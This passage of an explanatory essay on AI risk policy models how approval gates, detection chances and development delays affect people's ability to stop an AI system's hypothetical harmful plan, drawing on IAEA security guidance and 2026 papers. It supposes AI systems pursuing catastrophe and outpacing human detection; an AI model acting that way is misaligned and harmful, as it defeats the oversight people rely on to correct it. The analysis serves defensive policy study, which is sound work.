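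Whether a system succeeds depends on how much of the slowness delays approval and how much delays the response. If the approval gate were as long as the response time, neither system could succeed, however fast or slow institutions were. If a system avoids the gate, only the response time matters. The stronger system needs 12 days, so it would then succeed in all three rows, while the weaker one would succeed only in the last.

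Institutions can also get faster and still become less able to prevent harm, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Suppose people once needed 90 days to respond to AI systems that needed 100 days to cause harm, so they could stop such attempts without an approval gate. If people cut their response time to 60 days but AI progress cuts the time to harm to 12, they now respond too late without a gate.

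### Delay before and after detection

These examples assume that people notice the attempt as soon as it begins. Designers of nuclear security systems do not assume this. According to technical guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on protecting nuclear sites, only delay after the first detection helps the response. A fence that holds up a thief for an hour does not help if no alarm has gone off, and neither does a 60-day wait for a permit if nobody is reading the application or investigating the applicant.

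The guidance calls a chance to detect an intruder timely if the guards need less time to arrive than the intruder needs to finish. Later chances do not count. If there are K timely chances and the i-th succeeds with probability pᵢ, the probability of interrupting the intruder is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K).

Suppose people have five chances to notice a harmful plan, with a 30% probability of noticing it each time. If the AI works slowly enough for four of those chances to come in time to stop the plan, people interrupt it 76% of the time. This falls to 30% if a faster AI leaves only one such chance, even though people are as likely to notice the plan each time as before. An approval gate late in the plan could delay it enough for the other chances to come in time again. Gates that require somebody to examine the request are better, because they add a chance of detection as well as a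 delay.

Guards who arrive in time must still win, so the IAEA multiplies the probability that they interrupt an attack by the probability that they then defeat the attackers. Similarly, a gate may give people plenty of time to confront a superhuman system without making them any more likely to defeat it.

### Using the time

Much the same reasoning applies to delaying AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides the danger into two parts. The first accumulates every month that an existing system is in the world. The second comes from each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing development adds months of the first risk, and it reduces the second only if safety research makes the next system less dangerous in the meantime.

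As an invented example, suppose the current system carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe a month and the next one would add 20 percentage points. Waiting a year adds about 6 points of risk from the current system. If a year of safety research halves the danger of the next system, that removes 10 points, so waiting lowers the total risk by about 4 points. If the research removes only a fifth of the danger, that removes 4 points, so waiting raises the total risk by about 2 points.

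Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on the monthly risk and a delay of at most a year. In the paper's main scenario, the final system's monthly risk would be 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 of the 30 available months, using all of a company's computing power. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any plan. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

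Waiting can also help because people learn. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, where dangers become clear with time, from learning by doing, where they become clear only as people develop or use the technology more. They recommend that a regulator limit how much a company may scale up a technology in each period, and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. Scaling up is irreversible in their model, but a company that has gone slowly can still stop if the evidence is bad.

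Slow adoption by hospitals and offices is a poor substitute for such a limit. It does not stop AI companies from building the next system, so the danger of each advance remains. It also delays some learning by doing, because people find fewer faults in systems they rarely use.
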